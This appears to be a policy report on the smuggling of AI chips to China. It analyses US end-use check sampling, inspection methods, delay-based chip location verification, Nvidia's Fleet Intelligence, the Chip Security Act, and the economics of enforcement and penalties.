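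The follow-up has been poor. The auditors examined 157 checks from fiscal years 2022 and 2023 that concerned possible diversion to Russia and Belarus. In 111 of them, BIS's case system lacked supporting records, and for seven the staff could not find even the trip report. BIS took as long as 706 days to add a party from an unverified check to its internal watch list, and it never added 15 parties. The auditors deliberately included every unfavourable and unverified check, so these failures may not be typical of BIS's work, but they occurred in the cases where a record was most likely to be needed. BIS has agreed to revise its procedures and training.

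### How many chips to check

If a share f of the chips is missing, a randomly chosen chip is present with probability 1 − f. The probability that all n chips checked are present is (1 − f)^n, so the probability of finding at least one missing chip is 1 − (1 − f)^n.

| Share missing | Missing from 4,000 chips | Chance that 30 checks find a gap | Checks needed for 95 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 400 | 96 per cent | about 30 |
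| 1 per cent | 40 | 26 per cent | about 300 |

If a fraction f of chips is missing, roughly 3 divided by f random checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. The total number of chips hardly matters. Three hundred checks are about as likely to reveal a 1 per cent loss among ten million chips as among a hundred thousand, so the inspector general's complaint that BIS checks less than 1 per cent of exported items is not strong. A better criticism in the same audit is that BIS specialists chose shipments by inconsistent methods, with one searching records up to a year old and another going back five years. Choosing suspicious shipments is a sensible way to catch offenders, but it can't show how much is missing overall.

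Detecting the loss of a fixed number of chips takes more checks as the total stock grows. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) considers a case in which 10,000 chips, enough for a large training cluster, are missing from a world stock of one million. A 90 per cent chance of detecting the loss requires 229 checks, or about 460 a year if repeated every six months. With a stock of ten million, the missing chips are only 0.1 per cent of the total, and the requirement rises to about 4,600 checks a year.

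If 50,000 of the roughly 136,000 processors Megaspeed imported were really missing, ten random checks against its import records would have had a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. The company has since announced an audit to account for all its restricted chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Outsiders would learn more from 300 random checks selected by BIS. If every chip checked were present, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1,400 were missing in total.

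The formula assumes that the checks are independent. Smugglers usually take whole servers, so an inspector learns little more from reading all eight chips in one machine than from reading one. Reading 32 chips in four servers therefore amounts to four checks. If a tenth of the servers are missing, the chance of finding a gap is 34 per cent, rather than the 96 per cent the formula gives when all 32 readings are counted as independent.

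The formula also assumes that inspectors never mistake a replica for a real chip. If they spot each replica they check with probability d, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − fd)^n. With 10 per cent of chips missing and half the replicas passing inspection, 30 checks have a 79 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. If every replica passes, the chance is zero however many checks are made.

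A company with two sites could show inspectors the same servers at both unless they visit both sites on the same day or test the chips' hardware identities. If chips are missing, there may be an innocent explanation, such as a repair that nobody recorded.

### Visits, video and return requests

Inspectors can sometimes check chips without traveling. The main methods are fixed cameras, a live video tour that the inspector directs, and an order to send a particular chip to a US embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours.

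| Method | Cost to the inspector | Burden on the owner | What it proves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit | High: travel and skilled staff | Access to the site and escorts | Sampled machines were there and working that day | Staging, if the owner has warning |
| Fixed cameras | Equipment and set-up, then low | Permanent cameras in the server rooms | Nobody visibly removed the equipment in view | False video; blind spots |
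| Guided video tour | A few hours of staff time | An employee with a camera | The equipment shown appears to be present | Staged rooms or AI-generated video |
| Return request | About $200 a chip, plus large fixed costs | Removing and shipping a chip | The owner can produce that chip quickly | Swapped identifiers or replicas |

Avellar and Grunewald rate visits and return requests "high" for effectiveness, and both live video tours and fixed cameras "medium". During a tour, the auditor can ask an employee to open a particular rack or hold up a code, so a prepared recording wouldn't work. Software that alters video in real time is a greater threat. Fixed cameras can carry a cryptographic certificate showing which device produced the pictures, and can be positioned to film one another to reveal tampering. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, uses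 cameras in housings that show signs of tampering. But reviewers would have many more harmless events to examine in a data centre, where technicians replace parts all the time, than in a nuclear store, where nothing may be moved for weeks.

A return request costs much more than $200 once the programme's fixed costs are included. CNAS budgeted for 33 staff, mostly in overseas offices, and a reserve of 100 replacement chips. Its total was $10.9 million for 500 checks a year (about $22,000 each) and $11.8 million for 5,000 (about $2,400 each). Schneider and colleagues had expected their programme of 5,000 checks to cost less than $5 million. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a trial in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, which would need far fewer staff.

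The burden on owners depends on what share of each site's chips BIS samples. CNAS's plan would recall about one chip in 2,000 each year. It assumed that data centres already replaced about 100 in 2,000 because of faults, but a later study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre found a rate closer to nine in 2,000. One extra removal would still be tolerable. Recalling 30 of the Malaysian company's 4,000 chips would be a heavier burden, since the company would normally replace only about 18 a year. Return requests therefore suit sampling a few chips from each of many owners, while visits suit checking one site thoroughly, because an inspector already in the building can test 30 servers without anyone shipping anything. Newer hardware strengthens the case for visits, because some Blackwell processors share a board with other processors and the owner would probably have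 to send the whole board.

The deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country. CNAS assumes that smugglers could not bring a chip back from China in time without great difficulty or a high risk of detection. That is less convincing in South-East Asia, a few hours' flight from southern China, so a limit of 24 hours would be better there than 48. Avellar and Grunewald would also require an established courier, whose records show where the parcel was sent from. Staff at the US post then need training to recognise a replica or a chip with another chip's identifier.

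None of these methods monitors a chip continuously. Delay-based location checks come closer, but they work only while the chip is running and connected to a network.

### What nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares controlling AI chips with controlling uranium. Nuclear inspection offers a model for monitoring chips with cameras, but it also shows that inspectors who rely on lists of declared items can miss undeclared ones. In the 1980s the IAEA mostly checked that nuclear material at declared sites matched governments' declarations. It failed to detect Iraq's undeclared nuclear weapons programme, the extent of which became clear only after the Gulf War of 1991.

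The agency then began to consider everything it could learn about a country's nuclear activities, not just whether each site's accounts balanced. Many governments have since accepted an "additional protocol", which gives inspectors access to more places, often at 24 hours' notice.

A chip registry could fail in the same way if a company showed inspectors every chip registered in its name while an affiliate bought others that nobody had registered. BIS would need to compare the registry with customs data, electricity use and sales on China's grey market, and send inspectors to places where the figures did not match.

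AI chips are in some respects harder to account for than nuclear material, since there are millions of them, private companies resell them, and one fits in a shoebox. But chip inspectors can accept more error than nuclear inspectors, because a few hundred missing chips would not support a leading AI developer. No treaty commits governments to admit chip inspectors, as treaties do for nuclear inspectors.

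### Why the host government must agree

US export law still applies to a chip abroad, but international law generally bars US officials from using their powers in another country without its consent. A BIS officer cannot force open a warehouse in Johor, and an American search warrant has no effect there.

BIS can make access a condition of trade instead. The *Code of Federal Regulations* lists a company's agreement to on-site reviews by US officials among the factors in granting validated end-user status. When BIS cannot confirm that a company is genuine, it can also put the company on its Unverified List, which brings extra restrictions. As a legal article on JD Supra notes, BIS can do this even if the host government prevented the check, so a willing company can lose business because its government refused.

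Before October 2022, the Chinese government had not allowed an end-use check for more than two years. BIS then announced that it could move companies from the Unverified List to the more restrictive Entity List if they did not allow a check within 60 days. The threat greatly improved access. Officials completed more than 130 checks in the following year, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). But 60 days is too long for a check on AI chips, because a company could move them several times before the inspector arrived.

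Private auditors need less from the host government because they enter at the owner's invitation and claim no official powers, though local law still applies to them. Asking the owner to send a chip back also avoids sending US officials into the building. But if the owner refuses to admit the auditor or the chip never arrives, someone with legal authority has to go in. This will usually be the host country's police or customs officers, who can act only if their own law gives them grounds.

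## Location checks built into the chip, and the law that would require them

An AI chip that is switched on and connected to a network can help show where it is without a site visit. In delay-based location verification, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server, regardless of where the owner claims the chip is.

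### From a signed reply to a distance

Each chip needs a unique secret key, stored where its owner can't read it. The check then has four steps:

1. A landmark server, whose location the checker knows and trusts, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and returns the signature.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip replied.
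4. The server converts the delay into the greatest possible distance.

The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare an answer in advance, and a replica server could not sign one at all.

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. In a round trip of 5 milliseconds, the signal can travel at most 1,000 km, so the chip is within 500 km of the server. The maximum distance in kilometres is therefore 100 times the round-trip delay in milliseconds. The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables don't run straight, network equipment delays traffic and the chip takes time to sign. Each millisecond of signing time adds 100 km to the maximum distance unless the server can safely subtract that time.

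If the landmark is in Singapore, a 5-millisecond reply puts the chip in a circle that includes Johor, Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra. That rules out Thailand and, by a wide margin, mainland China. A reply from Hainan, an island in China's far south about 2,000 km from Singapore, would take at least 20 milliseconds, and one from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 26. A 5-millisecond reply can't show whether a chip licensed for Johor has moved to Singapore, since both are well inside the circle.

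A slow reply proves little about where a chip is. A chip that takes 30 milliseconds to reply could be anywhere within 3,000 km of the server, including Shenzhen, but it could also be in Johor on a congested connection. The server should therefore repeat the check many times and keep the fastest result, because congestion can't cut the delay below the physical minimum for the distance. One quick reply is enough to show that the chip is near the server at that moment.

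The method is harder to use close to China. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the border, so a landmark there would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds, and signing could use up much of that time. This matters because some of the shipments C4ADS traced went through Vietnam.

### Costs, weaknesses and silent chips

Using figures from Brass and Aarne's earlier study, Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware (the low-level software built into a device) would cost under $1 million. A network of landmark servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. At the price in the Zheng case, $12.5 million would buy about 47 servers. That amount is also close to what CNAS budgeted for recalling 5,000 chips a year, but landmarks could check every connected chip every day.

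A rudimentary prototype already works on the H100. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method "not invasive" and "high" for effectiveness, the same effectiveness rating they give an inspector's visit. They also write that an adversary could defeat it by slowing the replies to obscure a chip's location, using unusually fast connections to make the chip seem closer than it is, or taking over a landmark server and falsifying its timings.

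Slowing the replies is the least worrying of these because it can't make a chip pass. Fast connections are mainly a danger if the checker bases the limit on normal speeds on the public internet. A limit based on physics leaves much less room. Even at the speed of light in air, about 300 km per millisecond, a 5-millisecond round trip means the reply came from no more than 750 km away, which is far less than the distance from Singapore to China. A compromised landmark is more serious, since it can pass a chip anywhere in the world. So is a stolen key, because whoever holds it can answer in the chip's place. Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing many landmarks near high-risk countries and registering each chip to a specific location. Dividing the landmarks among more than one operator would also help.

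The checks can't begin until someone has installed the chip and connected it to a network, so a landmark would have received no response from Company-1's servers while they were allegedly on their way to China. A Chinese buyer can also block the messages. A smuggled chip will therefore usually fail to respond, and will very rarely send a reply from China.

A missing response to a location check is still useful if someone knows how many chips should be responding. The hypothetical Malaysian company ordered 4,000 chips for a site with enough power for 1,200. If 1,200 chips respond from Malaysia and the other 2,800 have not responded three months after delivery, BIS knows which company to visit and how many chips to ask about. The reason could be innocent, such as a late electricity connection. BIS would have to set a date by which every chip should have responded, and then send inspectors to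 the sites that missed it.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has software that does part of this job. It announced the tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as a way for data centre operators to monitor their chips' temperature, power use and faults. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that the software was optional and that a smuggler would not install it.

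On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it "will require Fleet Intelligence" for "non-US Neocloud providers", meaning newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. It described the software as a secure tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. Nvidia gave no start date, though EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) treats the requirement as having begun that day. Earlier in November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* covered a report that cloud providers must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners.

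The customer installs a small program on each server that sends readings to a service run by Nvidia. Nvidia says in its technical description that the program can read the machine's state but can't change its settings. It has published the code so that customers can see what the program collects. Once a day, or on request, a chip also signs measurements of its own configuration. Nvidia's service compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. According to EconoTimes, Fleet Intelligence estimates location by combining these readings with communication delays and other technical measurements.

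The signed checks work only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation. Fleet Intelligence can monitor an H100 or H200, but it doesn't verify the chip's identity this way. The H100 prototype suggests Nvidia could add something similar. Until it does, the tool will be weaker for the generation that makes up most of the chips in the Hsu case.

Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if all of them were B200s, they would have made up only about 1 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, going by Epoch's figures. The new requirement will raise the number and should catch companies like Megaspeed, but it doesn't cover a university, a reseller or a shell company in Houston. Nvidia runs the service and profits from sales to the customers it would be checking, so BIS should directly receive the list of chips that aren't reporting, instead of asking for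 it during an audit.

### The Chip Security Act

A law could extend such checks to every exporter. Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025 and leads it with Bill Foster, a Democrat. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026 (wtfvote.us's *Chip Security Act*). The Super Micro charges a week earlier had made the effort more urgent (Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026)). The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, argued that if the United States exports advanced chips, it needs confidence that China's military won't get them (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026)).

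In late June Huizenga proposed adding a longer version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), to the House's defence bill. Congress has yet to vote on the compromise defence bill. The version in that bill seems to keep the choice of methods in the earlier drafts, but the negotiators may have changed the June deadlines and exceptions.

Under the June amendment, Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every AI chip that a company exports, reexports or transfers abroad. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a country under a US arms embargo, or to another country that Commerce names. The term sounds like a piece of hardware, but the amendment permits four kinds of method:

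- periodic audits or inventories at the end user's approved site;
- periodic attestations by a US-based company, its subsidiary or another body that Commerce considers reliable, confirming that all the chips are accounted for;
- delay-based location checks using a trusted landmark server;
- any other method, or combination of methods, that Commerce decides can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

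Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. For instance, it could accept Microsoft's attestation for a data centre that Microsoft runs in Malaysia, but require both delay checks and audits from a locally owned company there. An American company would have to show that it keeps continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal, so it could not vouch for servers it had sold.

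| Time after enactment | If the president signs in late December 2026 | What Commerce must do |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | July 2027 | Tell Congress which methods it plans to propose |
| 270 days | September 2027 | Propose regulations |
| 1 year | December 2027 | Issue the final rule and require the mechanisms |
| 2 years | December 2028 | Report on possible improvements, then repeat yearly for three years |

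After each review, Commerce would have up to two more years to require any improvements it had identified, but it could decide not to. Better mechanisms might therefore not become compulsory until the end of 2030, if at all.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March text, under which Commerce's final rule "includes a reporting requirement". Companies would have to inform BIS if a mechanism still could not confirm, after a reasonable time for repairs, that a chip had not been diverted, or if there was evidence of tampering. The June amendment makes this requirement optional for Commerce, whose rule "may include" it.

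That small change could matter more than the choice of mechanism. Smuggled chips mostly won't respond to location checks, and a duty to report every failure to confirm a chip's location would cover them. Without the duty, a seller could learn that 2,800 of a customer's chips had never responded and not tell BIS. The seller might still be liable for any further sales to that customer, but BIS would have lost months it could have spent looking for the missing servers.

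The June amendment would also let Commerce keep a record of each exported chip's location and end user, and require companies to supply the information. This would give a chip registry a firm legal basis. Rehman objects that the record is optional, which is a fair complaint because BIS could not spot chips that fail to report their location without such a record.

The Act exempts chips inside the United States, so it would not have applied to Hsu's first order until he exported it, and he would have been very unlikely to comply then. Nvidia would probably put the same firmware in all its chips, but nobody would have to use it for domestic sales.

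### The dispute over the Act

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), citing an interview in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Foster later said Nvidia's own representatives had responded "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions. They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

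Foster co-sponsors the bill, so he has an interest in making it look practical, and nobody else has confirmed the conversation. But Nvidia's later conduct supports his account. Within three weeks of the interview, the company was promising to make its cloud customers abroad verify the location of their chips with a tool already in use on 100,000 chips. It is therefore hard to argue that location checks are infeasible. A better criticism is that they are untested, because the customers using the tool chose to install it, and their experience shows little about how well it would work against a determined smuggler. The June amendment partly answers this criticism too, since Commerce could fall back on audits if delay checks proved unreliable.

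A more lasting concern among security experts is that attackers can try to exploit any channel through which a chip communicates with an outside server. Foreign intelligence services, as well as BIS, would also be interested in records of where a country's AI chips are. The June amendment provides that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, restrict where a chip will run, require physical changes to hardware for location checks, or meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity. Commerce would also have to work out how the rules apply in countries whose laws restrict sending data abroad.

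These protections are limited. Under one clause, the Act does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, but that clause does not ban kill switches, and another preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers. Privacy also depends on how much information companies have to send. A delay check needs only a signed number and a time, whereas Fleet Intelligence also gathers power, temperature and usage data that could reveal a good deal about a customer's business. Commerce could meet most of the privacy objection by requiring only the signed reply and leaving the rest optional.

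Foreign buyers may still object. A government that wants its own AI infrastructure has reason to hesitate before buying chips that report to a server under American control, and it can look elsewhere. Techkoll reported on 9 December that Malaysia is building two separate sovereign AI systems with American and Chinese technology. For now, limited Chinese production makes it difficult to replace American chips on a large scale. The amendment would let Commerce waive the requirements, but only if it found that they unduly burdened American competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that Commerce's other powers were inadequate to deal with competing foreign chips. Commerce would also have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative case.

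Buyers might also welcome location checks if they made licences easier to get. The amendment tells Commerce to consider looser export rules for countries whose chips carry the mechanisms. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a base in Malaysia, complained to Martin that the November licensing rules put honest, vetted customers through "an entirely new layer of compliance". But he said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to use it helped those customers get approval. He is only one reseller, but his reaction makes sense, because a buyer who needs a licence has more to gain from a location check than one who could have bought the chips freely.

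China is likely to object to location checks. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20, after American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips. Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* that when Nvidia introduced its monitoring software that December, it had to deny that the software contained a kill switch. Beijing could tell Chinese companies not to buy licensed chips with a location mechanism. Nvidia would lose some lawful sales, but this would not weaken checks on chips in Malaysia or Thailand, where the mechanism is most needed.

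The greater risk is that Chinese warnings about American "back doors" persuade buyers in other countries. Foster's next proposal may make those warnings more credible. According to Newsroom America, he plans stricter legislation next year that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate, verified before they could connect. Washington could in effect switch off such chips by refusing permission, so the proposal would undercut the assurance that the present bill offers foreign customers.

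Other critics think the Act requires too little. Rehman, who writes that she has no legal experience, points out that audits need only be "periodic", which could give companies time to stage what auditors see. The word still allows surprise visits, and Commerce could require them in its regulations. Congress could remove the doubt by adding "unannounced". Delay checks have an advantage over audits because a landmark can query a chip at random times without anyone visiting the site.

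Rehman also objects to the timetable. The May 2025 version gave Commerce 180 days each to require the mechanisms and to set up reporting, and the committee doubled both periods to a year. She suspects that the chip industry pressed for the delay. At the rate implied by SemiAnalysis's trade figures for 2026, about 220,000 more chips could reach China before the rule has to take effect. Some of the extra time is justified, because badly designed firmware on millions of chips would be hard to fix. But Commerce doesn't have to wait for the deadlines, and it could require audits and delivery records within months while engineers finish the location checks.

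## Investigating and punishing smugglers

A chip that never responds to a location check gives investigators a lead, but they still have to find out who moved it and prove it. Other leads come from informers, suppliers who turn down a suspicious order, customs records and intelligence agencies. Most leads end up with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which had about 150 criminal investigators in mid-2025, according to its *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025). Some of these investigators work from the offices of the FBI or of Homeland Security Investigations, which also pursues smugglers.

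BIS agents had an average of 26 open cases and 19 leads each. Agents doing similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security typically had six to ten cases. BIS published these figures to support a request for more money, but even if they are somewhat inflated, many leads must wait a long time.

### From a lead to a conviction

| Step | Who takes it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a shipment | BIS agents or US customs | Grounds for suspicion, and goods that US officers can reach |
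| Seizing it | BIS agents, customs or Homeland Security | Probable cause, and a court order to keep the goods if the owner contests the seizure |
| Civil fine or loss of export privileges | BIS and Commerce Department lawyers | Evidence that a violation more likely than not occurred; often no proof of intent |
| Entity List | Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury | Specific facts suggesting a risk to US security or foreign policy |
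| Indictment | Justice Department and a grand jury | Probable cause |
| Conviction | A federal court | A guilty plea, or proof beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant acted wilfully |
| Extradition | Justice and State, then the foreign government and its courts | Usually a treaty, and conduct that is a crime in both countries |

Investigators also need an engineer from BIS's licensing staff to determine whether the goods required a licence. BIS had 33 technical staff for this work in 2025, some of whom testify in court. Whether a licence was required can depend on the date of export. For example, an exporter could send a server to a Malaysian buyer without a licence in October 2026 but not in December.

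BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of the unlawful transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. For a wilful violation, a court can impose a criminal fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. It can also order the defendant to forfeit the goods or the proceeds, which in a large case will be worth far more than the criminal fine.

Adding a company to the Entity List doesn't require a conviction, so it is often the quickest way to act against a company abroad. It works well against a business with a reputation and long-term suppliers, but the owners of a front company can register a new one.

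Extradition is the hardest step. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, so Shao, the Chinese businessman in the Super Micro case, is safe from trial as long as he stays there. It has treaties with Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, but breaking US export rules may not be a crime in those countries. Lying to a supplier to obtain goods usually is, so prosecutors have a better chance of extraditing a suspect if they can also show fraud.

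A defence lawyer told Gerut that most investigations take years (*Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, 2026). In the Zheng case, about two years passed between the anonymous email to BIS and the charges. BIS's enforcement chief, David Peters, supports extending the time limit for bringing cases from five years to ten, according to Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* (2026). A longer limit would keep some older cases from expiring, but smugglers could still earn a lot before they are charged.

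### Money and staff

| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS enforcement unit | $87 million | $122 million | $301 million |
| Whole bureau | $191 million | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement officers abroad | 12 (mid-2025) | 25 | 65 |

The head of BIS, Kessler (2026), told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* that his enforcement unit's budget for fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, was $122 million. That covers every kind of controlled export, from aircraft parts to chemicals, but not the cost of prosecutors, the FBI or customs officers. The figure is often given with the wrong date, as in CyberScoop's *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* (2026), where Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies gives it as federal spending on policing export controls in 2025.

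For fiscal 2026, the administration asked for $303 million for the whole bureau. Congress granted $235 million, $44 million more than the year before, according to the House Appropriations Committee.

Congress has not settled the 2027 budget. The House bill, described in the House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*, would provide the full $450 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee's November draft, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026), would provide $414.2 million, still 76 per cent more than in 2026.

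Stopgap funding runs out on 11 December. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) would extend it to 19 March 2027. The measure would give two other parts of the government full-year budgets, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open* (2026), but not BIS. Stopgap funding normally stays at the previous year's rate, so BIS probably can't start most of its planned hiring before spring.

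The request would add 370 enforcement positions to the current 299. The new positions are for 290 agents, 57 analysts and 23 support staff. These make up the whole increase, so they must include the 40 extra officers abroad. In mid-2025 BIS had officers in ten cities, including Singapore, Taipei, Hong Kong and Dubai, but none in Malaysia or Thailand. If even ten of the new officers went to South-East Asia, BIS could visit far more of the region's data centres and follow up while the evidence was fresh.

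Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argues that new agents would pay for themselves through fines (Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026)). *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026) reports that the enforcement unit brought in over three times its budget in fiscal 2025, with $192 million in penalties, more than $81 million in criminal forfeitures and $5 million in restitution. But in fiscal 2024 the same sources brought in only about $30 million, roughly a third of what the unit cost.

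The results vary because a few large settlements dominate them. Sheppard Mullin expects the more than $258 million in civil penalties from the first six and a half months of fiscal 2026 to become the norm, but a single settlement with the equipment maker Applied Materials accounts for $252 million of that total. Fines are also a poor measure of success against smuggling. An agent can bring in more money by investigating large American companies than by stopping a shell company from shipping 2,000 chips, which may produce almost no fines.

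### Who has paid the penalties

In the year to May 2026, BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology smuggled to China, according to Gerut. Very little of that money seems to have come from AI chip smugglers.

Applied Materials paid $252 million for sending $126 million worth of chipmaking equipment to China through a South Korean subsidiary. The legal maximum is twice the value of the goods, which is what it paid. Cadence, which makes chip design software, agreed to pay BIS $95 million for supplying a Chinese military university. Its total penalties, including the criminal case, were more than $140 million, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. The two companies account for 83 to 93 per cent of the $420 million, depending on how much of Cadence's criminal penalty that total includes. AI chips can account for at most $73 million.

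AI chip cases have mainly produced arrests, guilty pleas and seized goods. These can matter more than fines, since seized chips never reach a Chinese data centre and a broker may fear prison more than a financial loss. But the headline total of fines is mostly evidence that BIS can collect from large companies that want to keep doing business in the United States.

### When smuggling pays

Epoch AI's list of cases includes a deal in which a broker known as Mike reportedly bought 4,800 chips for $180 million and resold them for $230 million. A smuggler makes $50 million on such a deal but loses the $180 million if the chips are seized on the way.

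If the only penalty for getting caught is losing the goods, the average profit in millions of dollars is 230(1 − p) − 180, where p is the chance of getting caught. Smuggling is profitable on average as long as p is below 50/230, or about 22 per cent.

If the government also collects a fine of twice the purchase price, or $360 million, the average profit falls to 230(1 − p) − 180 − 360p. Smuggling then pays only if p is below 50/590, or about 8.5 per cent.

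The chance of getting caught that would make a deal unprofitable depends heavily on the profit margin. Another broker on Epoch's list reportedly sold about 2,000 chips for $103 million, and Epoch estimates that they originally cost about $50 million. The table gives the break-even chance for each deal.

| What a caught smuggler loses | $180 million deal | $50 million deal |
|---|---|---|
| The goods | 22 per cent | 51 per cent |
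| The goods and a fine of twice their price | 8.5 per cent | 26 per cent |
| Only the fine, because the chips have already been sold | 14 per cent | 53 per cent |
| Nothing, because the chips have been sold and nobody collects the fine | Always pays | Always pays |

Epoch's median detection rate of about 25 per cent is above the 22 per cent threshold, but the larger deal could still make money, because that rate includes cases discovered after the chips reached China and the smugglers had been paid. Seizures are much rarer. Epoch's medians imply about 450,000 smuggled chips through 2025, which would have cost roughly $10 billion at the price Hsu paid. Agents seized more than $50 million in goods and cash in his case, about half of 1 per cent of that total. Even ten seizures of that size would leave the chance of losing the goods far below 22 per cent.

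These sums leave out freight, bribes and the risk of prison. That risk is a serious deterrent for someone in Houston or New York, but much less so for a broker in Shenzhen who can avoid travelling. A network can therefore keep most of the profit in China and pay people abroad to take the legal risk.

If an established server builder earns 10 per cent on a sale, a 5 per cent chance of the maximum fine, twice the sale's value, cancels the expected profit. The House Select Committee blames "tight statutory caps" for weak compliance, and Peters also wants higher maximums. He points out that arms export law allows about $1.2 million per violation, against $374,000 for the goods BIS controls. But BIS can already exceed $1.2 million on any sale worth more than $600,000, about the price of three AI servers. On large orders, suppliers have more reason to doubt that BIS will prove a violation than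 to think the maximum fine is small.

The committee also wants chief executives to personally certify certain high-risk licence applications and to face civil and criminal liability for knowing or reckless falsehoods. This would make it harder for senior managers to leave awkward questions to their staff, but it would not affect smugglers who never apply for a licence.

### Why front companies often don't pay

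A front company may own little more than a bank account, which its organisers can empty as soon as the chips have shipped. If BIS fines the company two years later, the owners can let it close instead of paying. US authorities can seize money or goods within their reach, including payments that pass through American banks, but courts in most countries won't enforce another government's penalties. BIS can also bar the company from receiving American goods until it pays, but this has little effect if the owners never meant to use the company again.

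Foreign companies pay fines when they have a business to protect. The Chinese telecoms company ZTE, which depended on American parts, accepted penalties of $1.19 billion. Congress could double the maximum fine from twice the value of the goods to four times, but a shell company in Bangkok would pay neither. To recover money from a network that uses shell companies, investigators have to identify the people behind it and freeze their assets before the money is moved elsewhere.

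### Rewards for informers

An insider can tell investigators where the chips and the money are while both are still within reach. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would create a BIS programme to reward people who report export violations and protect them from retaliation. The Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office. The House version left committee in April, and Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* shows no vote by the full House.

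BIS's yearly budget law already allows it to pay "awards of compensation to informers", but it rarely uses this power. The bill would replace it with a regular programme funded from penalties, modelled on a scheme at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. IAPS's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act* credits the SEC scheme with helping to generate more than $6 billion in penalties over the past decade. CNAS notes that the scheme gives informers between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalty.

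On the $180 million deal, the same percentages of a maximum fine would give an informer between $36 million and $108 million. That is more than most brokers could expect to earn from the deal, so everyone in the network would have reason to distrust everyone else. The reward would be most credible to an employee of a large supplier, because the supplier could pay the fine. A warehouse worker in Malaysia who reported a shell company might get nothing. Many of the firms the SEC penalises have plenty of money, as Applied Materials did when BIS penalised it. BIS would need to reward tips that lead to seized chips, as well as those that lead to collected fines, if it wanted to hear from the people who handle smuggled goods.

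CNAS also proposes letting private individuals sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty, as they already can in cases of fraud against the government. Private lawyers could then pursue cases that BIS has no time for. But the suits could expose an investigation too early, so they should stay sealed while prosecutors decide whether to take over.

### Intelligence and better data

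BIS agents can subpoena an American supplier's emails, but it is much harder for them to find out who in China ordered the chips, which intelligence agencies may already know. CNAS recommends that the director of national intelligence make export enforcement a top collection priority, and that intelligence analysts and BIS staff form a joint team. The team could also warn suppliers about particular buyers.

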